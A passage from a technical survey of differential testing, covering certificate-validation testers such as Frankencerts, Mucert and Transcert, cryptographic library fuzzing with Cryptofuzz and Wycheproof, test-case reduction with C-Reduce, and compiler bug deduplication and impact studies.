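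An attacker could therefore sign a false certificate for gmail.com with yesterday as its expiry date. The browser would warn that the certificate had expired but not that its issuer was untrusted. Users often click through expiry warnings because the usual cause is a careless administrator, so the expired date made the attack more likely to succeed. Comparing only "accept" and "reject" results would have missed this flaw. *DRLGENCERT* (2018), which used machine learning to choose each change to a certificate, later also found that libraries gave different warnings for the same certificate, each reporting only one.

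### Choosing changes by the code they run

Frankencerts are quick to generate, but most are redundant. Chen and Su's *Guided Differential Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2015) found that libraries rejected most of them for trivial parsing errors. Chen and Su's tool, Mucert, instead gradually changes a set of about 1,000 real certificates and measures how much of OpenSSL's code the set exercises.

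At each step, Mucert changes one certificate, for example by deleting a field or inserting another certificate into its chain. If the set still runs at least as many lines of code as before, Mucert keeps the change. If it runs fewer, Mucert may keep the change anyway, with a probability that depends on the number of lines lost. In one of Chen and Su's examples:

```
probability = e^(-0.033 * lines lost)
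```

A change that loses 20 lines has a 52% chance of staying, and one that loses 30 lines has a 37% chance.

Chen and Su also tried a greedy version of Mucert that kept only changes that made OpenSSL run more of its code. Its certificates made OpenSSL run about as much code as Mucert's did, but exposed only three or four distinct discrepancies, compared with between 17 and 28 for Mucert's. Many of Mucert's discrepancies came from variations it made after the amount of code run had stopped rising. Similarly, the changed formulas that exposed bugs in SMT solvers made the solvers run hardly any new code.

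Nie, Wan and colleagues, in *Coverage-directed Differential Testing of X.509 Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2023), measured coverage for each certificate rather than for the whole set. Their tool, Transcert, groups certificates that make OpenSSL run the same amount of its code. It then changes certificates and records which groups the changed ones fall into. A group's score is the number of different groups reached divided by the number of changes, so ten changes that lead to eight groups give a score of 0.8. Transcert chooses certificates from high-scoring groups more often because changing them is more likely to reach new groups.

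NEZHA, an earlier tool, keeps a changed certificate only if the libraries return a combination of results that no previous certificate produced, so it doesn't need to measure code coverage.

### Starting from the written rules

RFCcert, by Tian and colleagues, takes its tests from RFC 5280, the main standard for checking certificates. The tool extracts rules from the text and builds certificates that each follow or break one rule. Its developers needed only 89 certificates, but Nie and colleagues point out that RFCcert can miss a rule that lacks a word such as "must" or "should", and that a certificate built around one rule doesn't test how several rules interact.

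Nie and colleagues extracted 459 rules from RFC 5280. RFCcert's certificates tested 86 of them and Transcert's tested 120, including 85 that RFCcert's didn't. Transcert recombines existing certificates, and it missed the other 339 rules, often because those certificates lacked the necessary field. For example, none of the starting certificates restricted the names that an authority could certify, so Transcert never tested the rules about such restrictions.

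### Malformed certificates and language models

A library's parser reads a certificate's bytes and separates them into fields. Brubaker and colleagues missed a serious bug in GnuTLS's parser, which treated some reading errors as a successful check and so let attackers impersonate servers. They missed it because only a malformed certificate could trigger it, and every frankencert followed the format's grammar. *SBDT* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2023) applied differential testing specifically to certificate parsers. *RAT*, a 2026 project, uses language models to test how OpenSSL, GnuTLS and wolfSSL read revocation lists, in which authorities list the certificates they have cancelled.

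*Hallucinating Certificates* (Paracha, Posluns and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate certificates. A certificate is normally binary data, but it also has a readable text form that a model can imitate. Language models sometimes write text that looks right but makes no sense. When researchers used models to test compilers, the resulting invalid programs were a serious problem, but an invalid certificate can be a good test if it resembles a real one closely enough.

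The group's tool, MLCerts, found 26 distinct discrepancies among OpenSSL, LibreSSL, GnuTLS, MbedTLS and MatrixSSL. Transcert found 20 and Frankencerts found 2. The maximum possible was 30, because five libraries that each accept or reject a certificate can produce 2⁵ = 32 patterns, and in two of those all five agree.

Chen and Su counted the same way with nine libraries and browsers, for which there are 2⁹ − 2 = 510 patterns. By this measure, the 208 discrepancies from the original Frankencerts experiment come down to nine. Nie and colleagues also treated different error messages as different results, so their totals are higher:

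| Comparison | What it counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Su | patterns of "accept" and "reject", out of 510 | Mucert: 17 to 28 from 1,006 certificates; Frankencerts: 13 from 100,000 |
| Nie and colleagues, 10,000 rounds | patterns including error messages, on average | Transcert: 71; NEZHA: 50; Frankencerts: 6 |
| Nie and colleagues, one hour | patterns including error messages | NEZHA: 40; Transcert: 31; Frankencerts: 6 |
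| Paracha and colleagues | patterns of "accept" and "reject", out of 30 | MLCerts: 26; Transcert: 20; Frankencerts: 2 |

RFCcert isn't in the table because it doesn't work in repeated rounds. Its 89 certificates produced 10 of the patterns that Nie and colleagues counted, while 10,000 frankencerts produced fewer.

Transcert did better than NEZHA when both ran for the same number of rounds, but worse when both ran for an hour. Measuring OpenSSL's code took Transcert about eight seconds per round, while a whole NEZHA round took about half a second. Nie and colleagues had to rebuild NEZHA because the original no longer ran, and they gave their version Transcert's ways of changing certificates, so the original might have performed differently.

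Different bugs can produce the same discrepancy, so none of these figures is a count of bugs. In the Frankencerts experiment, MatrixSSL was the only library that ignored path lengths and the only one that accepted version 2 certificates as intermediate authorities. These are different faults, but both make MatrixSSL accept a certificate that every other library rejects, so a tool that found both would be counted as finding one discrepancy.

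### Judging a disagreement against the standards

Testers decide which library is wrong by finding the rule that applies. In one of Transcert's chains, the intermediate authority had no name, and the certificate below it had an empty issuer field. OpenSSL accepted the chain because the two empty names matched. The other four libraries rejected it, which was correct because RFC 5280 requires the issuer field to contain a name.

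A majority vote would have been wrong about another chain, from the Frankencerts experiment. An authority with a path length of 0 had certified the last certificate in the chain, which also had the authority flag. Most libraries and all the browsers rejected this chain, but RFC 5280 explicitly allows it, because the path length limits only intermediate certificates and the last certificate isn't one. GnuTLS was the only library that accepted the chain because it applied the rule correctly. MatrixSSL also accepted it, but because it ignored path lengths.

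Sometimes the standards have no explicit rule. Nie and colleagues made a revocation list that revoked a certificate from a future date, such as 1 January 2088, and found nothing in the standards about such dates. NSS and MbedTLS treated the entry as invalid and accepted the certificate, while OpenSSL and GnuTLS rejected the certificate.

In other cases, the standards were unclear and the test reports led to proposed changes. Chen and Su reported a certificate with two copies of the extension that holds an identifier for its key. OpenSSL, GnuTLS, PolarSSL and MatrixSSL handled it differently. RFC 5280 clearly forbids two copies of the same extension, and PolarSSL's developers began rejecting such certificates. The report also led to a question about whether a client has to compare these identifiers when it builds a chain. The identifiers help a client find the right key when an authority has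 several, but three of the relevant standards were inconsistent. The question went to a mailing list of the IETF, which publishes these standards, and someone there suggested replacement text for a section of RFC 5280.

Nie and colleagues later reported a more basic ambiguity. According to RFC 5280, the main goal of checking a chain is to confirm that a key belongs to one kind of name "or" another, which left unclear what should happen when a certificate had neither. The IETF group replied that the document used its terms inconsistently and proposed a corrected sentence.

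Developers also break clear rules on purpose. GnuTLS used to check the key usage field, but its developers removed the check after complaints from people whose certificates had the wrong value there. OpenSSL's security team told Chen and Su that many certificates violate the standards, and that it couldn't reject them unless the violation clearly affected security. Developers may therefore refuse to change a library even when a tester shows that it departs from the standard.

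### A shared test suite with expected answers

Trail of Bits, a security company, collected difficult cases of this kind in x509-limbo, a public test suite it built while writing a new certificate checker for the Python library Cryptography. The suite combines new tests with existing ones, including a collection from Netflix. Each test contains a chain, the trusted roots and the expected answer (Woodruff, 2024, *Implementing X.509 path validation for Python*). Developers can therefore use the suite to check a single library, but Trail of Bits also ran it on several others and compared the results.

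The tests found libraries that accepted bad certificates and others that rejected good ones. Most libraries had at least one bug in handling name restrictions, and most miscounted path lengths when an authority had issued a certificate to itself. A very long chain made GnuTLS access memory outside the area set aside for it. The tests missed some bugs in Trail of Bits' own checker, including one in handling time zones. The company added a new test for each, and those tests then revealed bugs in other libraries.

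In 2026 the developers of the programming language Go added x509-limbo to their tests. Go's *x509limbo test* (2026) lists 52 cases where Go's result differs from the expected one. Go accepts 48 certificates that the suite lists as invalid and rejects four that it lists as valid. The developers marked at least seven of the 52 as possible mistakes in Go and gave reasons for most of the others. For example, Go accepts a serial number of zero because some important root certificates have one. It also doesn't enforce many of the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group whose requirements for website certificates are stricter than RFC 5280. According to Go's *crypto/internal/cryptotest*, recording the known differences lets the developers use the suite to catch new errors before they have dealt with the old ones.

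One of the four unexpected rejections concerns fractions of a second. If a certificate is valid until exactly noon and a client checks it half a second later, Go rejects it because noon has passed. The suite's expected result is acceptance, because the time in whole seconds is still 12:00:00. According to the test's description, neither interpretation is clearly right, and Go's developers treated changing their code as a low priority.

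## How cryptographic libraries were compared

TLS libraries can disagree about a certificate because the rules are unclear, but standards define the underlying cryptographic calculations much more precisely. A hash function, for example, turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. The hash function SHA-256 must produce the same 256-bit digest for the word "hello" in every library, so any difference is a bug.

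Many teams have written cryptographic libraries, in many programming languages, so testers have plenty to compare. Internal errors also tend to show in the output. A hash function mixes its data so thoroughly that one wrong bit in an early step changes about half of the digest's bits, whereas in a Csmith program a later statement may overwrite a wrong value before it affects the output.

Operations that use fresh random numbers are harder to compare, because two correct libraries can encrypt the same message differently. In *Hard-to-Find Bugs in Public-Key Cryptographic Software*, Steinbach, Großschädl and Rønne therefore consider differential testing suitable for deterministic operations, such as decrypting a message or checking a signature. To compare encryption or signing, a tester has to control or record the random numbers.

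### Faults that random inputs almost never reach

Public-key cryptography, which includes digital signatures, calculates with numbers hundreds or thousands of bits long. Most processors handle only 32 or 64 bits at a time, so a library splits each number into pieces, called words, and carries from one word to the next. People do the same with digits when they add on paper. Here each word holds three decimal digits:

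```
      217 | 640
   +  782 | 500
   ------------
  1 | 000 | 140
```

The right-hand words add up to 1,140, so the program writes 140 and carries 1. The left-hand words, 217 and 782, add up to 999, and the carry makes this 1,000, which produces another carry. If the programmer checks for a carry after adding 217 and 782 but forgets to check again after adding the 1, the program loses the leading 1 and returns 140.

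This fault occurs only when the left-hand words add up to exactly 999 and a carry arrives from the right, which happens in about one random sum in 2,000. With 32-bit words it is about one in 8.6 billion, and with 64-bit words about one in 37 quintillion. Such a rare fault can still matter because an attacker may be able to choose numbers that trigger it.

Testers can trigger such faults by favouring extreme values. If a generator sets a tenth of all words to the smallest possible value and another tenth to the largest, the code loses this carry in about one sum in 100, whatever the word size. Steinbach and colleagues recommend favouring numbers close to zero, to the upper limit of a calculation, and to the points where carries occur.

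Rare faults also occur outside arithmetic. ML-KEM is a method for agreeing on a secret key, and is intended to withstand quantum computers. To detect tampering, the recipient decrypts a message, encrypts the result again and compares it with what arrived. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-10097* describes a version of this check in the wolfSSL library that compared only the first 1,536 of 1,568 bytes. If a tester replaced the whole message with random bytes, the first 1,536 would almost never match, so the check would appear to work. Changing one randomly chosen byte would expose the fault about 2% of the time. An attacker who targeted the last 32 bytes could usually recover the private key with about 350 messages.

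### A wrong square in OpenSSL

In 2014 Bitcoin's developers were writing a library, libsecp256k1, to replace OpenSSL for signing transactions. In *libsecp256k1 testing* (2015), the developer Greg Maxwell describes how they compared its internal functions with OpenSSL's, using ordinary random numbers and numbers formed to trigger rare cases. The two libraries gave different results for the square of a number, and OpenSSL's was wrong.

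An advisory from OpenSSL (2015) confirms the bug (CVE-2014-3570) and credits Pieter Wuille, the main author of libsecp256k1, with reporting it. For a random number, the chance of a wrong square was 1 in 2⁶⁴ on the one affected 32-bit platform and 1 in 2¹²⁸ on 64-bit platforms. At a billion random tests a second, finding the bug would take on average almost 600 years on the 32-bit platform and 10²² years on a 64-bit one. According to Steinbach and colleagues, the bug had been in OpenSSL for ten years.

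OpenSSL rated the severity as low because nobody knew how to exploit the error. But the case is strong evidence for choosing inputs carefully. Some people had called a similar mistake in another signature program "a bug that can only be found by auditing, not by randomized tests", and Steinbach and colleagues also consider differential testing poorly suited to such rare faults. The Bitcoin developers found the OpenSSL error by comparison, without auditing the code. It probably helped that they compared the squaring function directly, since a tester who compares only finished signatures has little control over the numbers that function receives.

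Others soon found more arithmetic bugs with fuzzers. Hanno Böck, who runs the Fuzzing Project, used american fuzzy lop, a fuzzer that keeps an input if it makes the program take a new path through its code. By comparing OpenSSL with the library libgcrypt, he found a lost carry in OpenSSL's modular exponentiation, which raises a number to a power and takes the remainder after a division. The Fuzzing Project's *Mozilla NSS* reports a division bug in Mozilla's library, NSS, found by comparing it with OpenSSL. Böck and Mozilla's developers first thought this bug was minor because they believed NSS's cryptographic code didn't call the division function. They had overlooked a call in modular exponentiation, which the widely used RSA method depends on.

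### How Cryptofuzz works

Guido Vranken built a fuzzer that did this kind of comparison for arithmetic in general. It read four large integers from random data, performed the same additions, subtractions and divisions in two libraries, and raised an error if the results differed (Vranken, 2018, *libgmp differential fuzzer running on Google's oss-fuzz*). Vranken's later tool, Cryptofuzz, compares whole cryptographic operations across dozens of libraries.

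Cryptofuzz starts with a string of bytes from a general-purpose fuzzing engine and decodes it into an operation. The bytes might describe this task:

```
operation:  calculate a digest
method:     MD5
message:    60 bytes of data
```

Each library has a module, a small piece of code that translates the task into that library's function calls. If a library doesn't support MD5, an old hash function, its module returns nothing and Cryptofuzz leaves the library out of the comparison. According to the documentation of Mbed TLS, one of the libraries tested, Cryptofuzz compares the other results with OpenSSL's result or that of a library derived from OpenSSL. If a result differs, Cryptofuzz stops and saves the input in a file so a developer can repeat the test.

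Quarkslab's *Differential fuzzing for cryptography* reports that libgcrypt returned wrong MD5 digests for messages of 56 to 64 bytes, or those lengths plus any multiple of 64. MD5 works on 64-byte blocks and adds the message's length at the end, which takes eight bytes. If the last block already holds 56 or more bytes of the message, it has too little room for the length, so the program has to process an extra block.

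Cryptofuzz can also make one library do the same calculation in different ways, for example by encrypting a message all at once and then in several pieces. It also checks relationships between operations. For example, decrypting an encrypted message must return the original, even if the encryption used random numbers. It sometimes picks large numbers from a list of values that have triggered bugs before.

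OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously testing open-source software, runs Cryptofuzz. Its project description specifies separate test programs for libraries built with hand-optimised machine instructions and those built from ordinary C, because each version can have its own bugs. When two libraries give different results, the service notifies the developers of all the libraries.

In a two-hour test, Quarkslab found that 92% of Cryptofuzz's inputs were invalid, probably because the fuzzing engine often changed the bytes that record the length of each part of the input. Quarkslab's own fuzzer, which changed inputs without breaking their structure, generated half as many inputs but completed about eight times as many encryptions.

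Even so, Cryptofuzz found a great many bugs. Vranken, in *Cryptofuzz*, lists 197 entries, three of which have no description yet. They include:

| Library | Fault |
|---|---|
| Go | accepted a signature it should have rejected |
| BearSSL | mishandled a carry in arithmetic for elliptic curves, a basis for many signatures |
| OpenSSL | encrypted differently when a message arrived in pieces |
| OpenSSL and BoringSSL | returned the divisor as a remainder instead of 0 |
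| Botan | produced invalid signatures |

BoringSSL is derived from OpenSSL, so comparing only those two might never have exposed their shared error.

Many entries in Cryptofuzz's list of bugs are crashes or memory errors that it could have found in a single library, so the list isn't a count of wrong answers. It isn't a count of security flaws either. In *Bugs found by Cryptofuzz* (Biggers, 2020), a Linux kernel developer points out that fuzzers easily find large numbers of bugs whose effect on security is usually unclear.

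### Project Wycheproof

Google's Project Wycheproof is a collection of inputs known to cause trouble, each stored with its expected result. Some contain numbers that can make a library lose a carry in its arithmetic, and others are forged signatures or invalid keys that a library must reject. Trail of Bits' *wycheproof* describes three labels for these results: valid, invalid, and acceptable, the last for cases where libraries may reasonably differ.

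Like the certificate tests in x509-limbo, the collection can test a single library and expose a mistake that every library shares. It also covers known rare cases on every run, even those a random generator would be unlikely to produce. When someone finds a serious bug in one library, the project can add a test to check the others for it.

The collection can't replace random comparison, because it covers only problems someone has already thought of. When it launched the project, Google (2016) warned that passing the tests didn't mean a library was secure. Volunteers now maintain the collection, which was updated in November 2026 (C2SP, *wycheproof*).

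Tests of ML-KEM in 2026 show how the two approaches complement each other. An ML-KEM public key consists mostly of numbers from 0 to 3,328, but each is stored in 12 bits, which can hold values up to 4,095. The standard requires a library to check that the numbers are in range before using the key. Symbolic Software (2026) ran a fixed set of tests on many libraries and found that three lacked this check, including the reference code from ML-KEM's designers. Cloudflare's library, CIRCL, failed none of the tests.

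A month later, the blogger bshastry compared CIRCL with four other libraries in about 181 million calls and found a gap in the same check. An ML-KEM secret key contains a copy of the public key. CIRCL checked public keys it received separately, but not the copy inside a secret key, so it accepted a secret key that Go's library rejected. Cloudflare's developers declined to change this. According to bshastry (2026), reading the code revealed a different missing check in BoringSSL that the comparison hadn't exposed.

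### Comparing TLS handshakes

Before encrypting anything, a TLS client and server exchange messages, called a handshake, to agree on a protocol version and cryptographic methods. Walz and Sikora, in *Exploiting Dissent*, tested how five servers responded to the client's first message. They started with one valid message, randomly deleted, copied or changed parts of it, and often corrected the length fields so that the servers wouldn't reject it immediately. They compared whether each server continued or stopped, and with which error, and traced the discrepancies to 16 issues. The most serious was in MatrixSSL, which read past the stated end of the message. An attacker on the network could add options there, and MatrixSSL would process them but leave them out of the record that both sides later use to detect tampering. Walz and Sikora saw no obvious way to exploit this. Some discrepancies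 arose because the TLS standard was vague about which errors a server must reject. In 2026 bshastry ran 34 hostile handshake tests of the newer ML-KEM method on Go and BoringSSL, and found no meaningful difference between them.

### Faults that leave the output correct

A cryptographic program can return the right result and still reveal a secret through the time it takes. If a program checks a secret code one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, a guess with a correct first character takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker can use this to find the code character by character. Quarkslab describes DifFuzz, a tool that looks for such leaks by running one program with the same public input and two different secrets. The tool compares the running times, or another measure of resource use, instead of the outputs.

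Developers often prevent timing leaks by making the program follow the same path whatever the secret is. This makes fuzzing harder, because fuzzers such as american fuzzy lop look for inputs that lead to new paths. When the Fuzzing Project tested OpenSSL's code for HMAC, a method of authenticating messages, the fuzzer found only two paths, where it would normally find dozens within seconds.

Weak random numbers can also leave every output looking correct. Sony signed software for its PlayStation 3 with ECDSA, a method that needs a new secret random number, k, for each signature. Steinbach and colleagues explain how reusing k revealed Sony's private key, d. A signature contains a number r, which depends only on k, and a number s, which also depends on the message's digest, h:

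```
s = (h + d * r) / k
```

The real calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime, but ordinary arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose d is 3, k is 2 and r is 5. A message with digest 5 gets s = 10, and one with digest 9 gets s = 12. An attacker sees the digests, r and both values of s, but not k or d. The digests differ by 4 and the values of s by 2, so k is 4 / 2 = 2. The first signature then gives d = (10 · 2 − 5) / 5 = 3, and the attacker can sign any software as Sony. Both signatures are valid, so every library would accept them.

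Finally, an application can misuse a library that works as intended. Many websites give a logged-in user a signed text called a JSON Web Token (JWT), which the user's browser sends back as proof of identity. In 2018 the library node-jose would check a token's signature with a key contained in the token itself. The standard allows tokens to contain keys, but an attacker could create a token, sign it with a new key and include that key, and the signature would match. An application that took a matching signature as proof that it had issued the token would let the attacker in.

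*Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses comparison to look for this kind of misuse. An AI agent writes unusual tokens, certificates and login messages, and runs each through every library that handles its format. The system covers 47 libraries in total. If one library accepts what others reject, it may have a bug, or it may leave a check to the application. In the second case, the system looks up which applications use that library, and an agent examines whether each one does the check itself. This produced more than 100 reports of possible vulnerabilities in applications, which were still under investigation when the paper came out. The comparison also exposed two severe flaws in wolfSSL, which its developers confirmed and fixed within hours. Anthropic's model Mythos had recently examined wolfSSL's code and missed both.

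## From a disagreement to a confirmed bug

A random tester running overnight can produce hundreds or thousands of failing inputs. Before developers can fix anything, someone has to check that each input is valid, shrink it, work out which failures share a cause and decide which program is wrong. According to *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)*, random testing found so many C compiler bugs that shrinking the test programs by hand delayed the bug reports.

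### Shrinking the failing program

Csmith found the most bugs with programs averaging 81 KB, but compiler developers ignore reports of miscompilations in random programs that long. Most of the code has nothing to do with the bug, and the developers don't have time to find the part that does. They expect the reporter to shorten the program first, a step called test-case reduction.

Zeller and Hildebrandt automated this in 2002 with a method called delta debugging. It needs a failing input and a script that checks whether a changed input still fails. Suppose a program has eight lines, and the compiler bug appears only if lines 3 and 6 are both present:

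```
remove 1-4    leaves 5 6 7 8        no bug, undo
remove 5-8    leaves 1 2 3 4        no bug, undo
remove 1-2    leaves 3 4 5 6 7 8    bug, keep the cut
remove 3-4    leaves 5 6 7 8        no bug, undo
remove 5-6    leaves 3 4 7 8        no bug, undo
remove 7-8    leaves 3 4 5 6        bug, keep the cut
remove 3      leaves 4 5 6          no bug, undo
remove 4      leaves 3 5 6          bug, keep the cut
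remove 5      leaves 3 6            bug, keep the cut
remove 6      leaves 3              no bug, undo
remove 3      leaves 6              no bug, undo
```

The reducer first tries to remove large pieces of the program, then halves the size of the pieces when it can't remove any more. It stops when it can't remove any single line. With a program of several thousand lines, the first few cuts may remove most of the code.

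Deleting lines eventually stops working, even if much of what remains is irrelevant. For example, a function may have a parameter that plays no part in the bug. If the reducer deletes the parameter from the function but not the matching argument from each call, the program no longer compiles. *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) presented C-Reduce, which can make both changes in one step.

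C-Reduce can make more than 50 kinds of change to a program. For example, it can replace `a + b` with `a`, copy a short function into the place that calls it, or split a struct into separate variables. Some changes make the program longer at first but allow larger cuts later. C-Reduce repeats all the changes until none helps.

Regehr and colleagues tried C-Reduce on 41 Csmith programs that compilers had miscompiled. The median size fell from 55,727 bytes to 192, usually within minutes. A widely used delta debugger that only deletes lines left a median of 6,559 bytes, still too long for a bug report. Testers now also use C-Vise, which Regehr (2026) describes as mostly C-Reduce with its core rewritten in Python. ddSMT is a similar tool for SMT formulas.

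### How shrinking can produce a false report

A reducer can turn a valid test into an invalid one. Regehr and colleagues give this example:

```c
int main(void) {
    int x;
    x = 2;
    return x + 1;
}
```

Suppose one compiler correctly returns 3 and another has a bug and returns something else. The reducer tries deleting `x = 2;`. The program now reads `x` before assigning it a value, which is undefined behaviour. On a common Linux system, GCC and LLVM return different results for the shortened program even with their optimisers off.

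If the script checks only whether the two compilers disagree, the reducer will keep this cut, and every later version of the program will lack the line that made it valid. The tester ends up with a very short program whose two different results are not evidence of a compiler bug.

The script therefore has to check for undefined behaviour after every cut. Regehr and colleagues used two strict checkers, Frama-C and KCC. KCC runs C programs according to a formal definition of the language. When they relied only on compiler warnings and two less strict tools, 12 of the 41 shortened programs had undefined behaviour. They thought a compiler team would start ignoring a tester after fewer than 12 such reports. But strict checking can be slow. One reduction with KCC took more than 38 hours.

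Compiler crashes need less checking, because developers usually fix a crash even if the program that causes it is invalid. *Who Fuzzes the Fuzzer?* reports that when Csmith's developers checked a shortened program by hand and found it was invalid, the cause was a bug in Csmith or the reducer.

The reducer may also switch to a different compiler bug. It runs the compiler on many unusual variants of a program, and *Reducers are Fuzzers* reports that these often trigger unrelated bugs. If the original bug is a crash, the script can guard against this by requiring the same error message each time. A miscompilation produces no error message, so Regehr and colleagues recommend fixing whichever bug the reduced program triggers and then running the original program again.

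### Deciding which compiler is wrong

A short program makes it possible to work out the correct output by hand. One of C-Reduce's results amounts to this:

```c
union { short whole; int low : 13; } a = { 30155 };
printf("%d\n", a.whole);
printf("%d\n", a.low);
```

The two members of the union share memory, but `low` uses only 13 bits of it. The lowest 13 bits of 30,155, read as an unsigned number, are 5,579. Since `low` is signed and its top bit is 1, its value is 5,579 − 8,192 = −2,613. The program should print 30155 and −2613, but GCC 4.4.0 produced code that printed 30155 twice.

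A report that developers can act on contains the program, the expected and actual output, the compiler's version and the command used to run it. A vote among compilers can suggest which one is wrong, but the report is more convincing if it also explains why the language requires the expected output.

That can be difficult even for three lines of code. According to an appendix to the C standard, the value of a union member was unspecified unless it was the last one stored. If that were right, GCC could have printed something else without being wrong. A later correction to the standard allowed programs to read such a member, so the report was valid. Testers of TLS libraries likewise had to look up the rule for each disputed certificate.

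### Many failures from one fault

In the Frankencerts experiment, Brubaker and colleagues recorded 62,022 certificates that made TLS libraries disagree. The certificates fell into 208 groups, or discrepancies, with only 15 root causes. A few of the discrepancies were benign, because the standard leaves some decisions to each library.

One fault can produce several discrepancies because a synthetic certificate may break several rules at once. For example, MatrixSSL accepted chains with too many authorities. OpenSSL might report the excess authority in one such chain, but report an unknown critical extension in another chain that had both problems. The two chains would then be in different groups, although MatrixSSL accepted both because of the same missing check.

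Compiler testers also get many failures from the same bug. For *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (2013), Chen, Groce and colleagues ran Csmith on an old version of GCC for a few days and collected 3,799 programs that triggered failures, all caused by only 46 bugs. Some bugs caused thousands of times as many failures as others.

Reduction removes some of the repetition, because C-Reduce also simplifies names and numbers, which can make different programs identical. After reduction, the 2,501 programs that had crashed GCC came down to 704 distinct ones. Reduction hardly helped with miscompilations, where 1,275 of 1,298 programs were still distinct.

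Chen and colleagues therefore sorted the programs so that a developer would see different bugs early. They measured how much two programs differed in their text and in how the compiler behaved while translating them. Each program added to the list is the one least like any program already there. If a developer has just seen a program with bit-fields, the next might have a loop, and the other bit-field programs come much later. The developer can also mark known bugs, which moves similar programs towards the end.

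This found miscompilation bugs 2.6 times as fast as a random order did, and crash bugs 32 times as fast. It is still only a guess about root causes, because two similar programs can trigger different bugs.

Bisection searches older versions of the compiler for the change that made a program start failing. Two programs that began to fail with the same change probably share a root cause. *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (2025) examines bisection as an alternative to comparing programs, which depends heavily on reducing them first.

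### Why frequent bugs hide rare ones

One version of LLVM miscompiled about 7.5% of Csmith's programs. A million tests would give about 75,000 wrong checksums, and a bug that affected one program in a million would account for only one of them. A tester has little chance of picking out that program. If that program also triggered a common bug, its checksum could be wrong for two reasons.

Once developers fix the common bug, most of the failures disappear and the rare ones become visible. Yang and colleagues concentrated on GCC and LLVM rather than commercial compilers mainly for this reason. LLVM's developers usually fixed a reported bug within a week, and the testers could then run Csmith on the corrected compiler.

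If nobody fixes the bug, the tester has to stop generating programs that trigger it. For example, if a compiler often mishandles bit-fields, the tester can leave them out, but this also hides every other bug involving bit-fields. Chen and colleagues knew of several industrial compiler developers who stopped using Csmith while it was still finding bugs, because sorting through its failures took too much time.

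Open-source projects can have the same problem. In November 2012, Chen and colleagues counted 2,403 open bugs in GCC's database, excluding the least important. Their median age was about two years. A generator that often triggers such bugs will report them again every night.

AI agents have made closed products easier to test because they can work around known bugs, as they did for Lebar with NVIDIA's ptxas. Open source still had an advantage, because Lebar could apply AMD's fixes immediately and could have written others if they had been urgent.

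To test a fix, the tester runs the short program on the corrected compiler, then the original long one in case it had triggered a different bug. Developers can keep the short program as a regression test, which they run on later versions to check that the bug hasn't returned. Sometimes they have to reopen a report because the fix was incomplete.

### Do these bugs affect real programs?

Some of the bugs that Csmith found also affected ordinary programmers, although developers at Digital had objected that no customer would write the strange programs produced by McKeeman's generator. On eight occasions, four in GCC and four in LLVM, application developers reported a miscompilation that Yang and colleagues had already reported. Eight is a minimum, because it includes only reports that compiler developers explicitly marked as duplicates. GCC's developers also gave 25 of the group's bugs their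 highest priority.

Eight duplicates among more than 325 bugs don't show how often the rest cause trouble. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) measured this directly for 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Random testing tools, including Csmith, Orion and YARPGen, had found 27 of them. Users had reported ten, and Alive, a tool that tries to prove LLVM's optimisations correct, had found the other eight.

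For each bug, the researchers took the compiler from just before the fix and from just after it. They used both to build 309 software packages from Debian, a version of Linux, with more than ten million lines of code in total. If the machine code differed, they ran the package's own tests on both versions:

| Who or what found the bugs | Bugs | Bugs that changed at least one package | Share of builds that changed | Failed tests |
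|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing tools | 27 | 12 | 6% | 1 |
| Users | 10 | 2 | 2% | 1 |
| Alive | 8 | 2 | 7% | 0 |

The randomly found bugs caused one failure, in the command-line shell zsh. A further experiment with the database SQLite, which has very thorough tests, produced one more, but the compiler had miscompiled the test code rather than SQLite itself.

When a compiler fix changes a program's machine code, the old code wasn't necessarily wrong. Developers sometimes fix a bug by turning off an optimisation even in many cases where it was harmless. Marcozzi and colleagues examined all 52 functions affected by one bug found by Csmith and thought none of them could fail. Other bugs could cause a failure only in very specific circumstances.

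The objection is therefore partly right, because most of these bugs rarely affect ordinary software. But the same was true of the bugs users had reported, each of which had already caused trouble in at least one real program. The study gives no reason to take a compiler bug less seriously just because a random program exposed it. However, it included only ten user-reported bugs, too few to show that randomly found bugs are worse.

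The package tests may also have missed failures. Where the researchers could measure coverage, the median test suite ran only 47% of a package's statements. The researchers didn't study effects on security, where an attacker may deliberately trigger even a rare fault.

Developers' labels were a poor guide to a bug's effects. The four LLVM bugs labelled "release blocker" changed 0.8% of builds, while those with the ordinary label changed 6%. Four bugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference makes GCC's 25 high-priority labels weaker evidence of harm than the eight duplicate reports.

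### What each bug cost and what AI agents now do

Yang and colleagues estimated in 2011 that each compiler bug they found had cost less than $1,000, including salaries, machines and university overhead. By then, finding one more cost much less because they had already built Csmith. The estimate excludes the time compiler developers spent fixing the bugs.

AI agents now do several of the steps that once needed an expert. Lebar's agents adjusted the fuzzer and shrank the failing programs, but they did not determine how many root causes the failures had.

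Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models*, built an agent specifically to reduce programs. An ordinary reducer first makes the easy cuts, and the agent then looks for changes that depend on what the program does. In one LLVM test, the agent found that a variable always held 165. C treats that value as true, so the agent could remove the variable from a condition that required both the variable and another value to be true. The final program had 49 tokens, while C-Reduce's had 68.

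The agent reduced 30 C programs to an average of 82 tokens, compared with 135 for C-Reduce, although C-Reduce did better on three of them. The agent also took less than half as long on average. Ordinary software checks that the bug still appears after every proposed change, so a bad suggestion wastes time but doesn't replace the working test. Each reduction cost about 3.5 cents in model fees. For another two cents, a second agent turned successful changes into ordinary code that later reductions could use without a model.

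Agents can also write fixes from the shortened programs, as Codex did for the C compiler that Claude wrote. In one case, careless reduction left undefined behaviour in the shortened program, Codex tried to make the compiler handle it, and Regehr had to discard Codex's work.

Ni and Li's Archer, which used agents to review changes to LLVM, cost about $20 for each faulty change it found. Unlike the 2011 estimate, that figure leaves out the researchers' salaries. LLVM's developers also still had to judge each report.

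## Whether independent implementations fail on the same inputs

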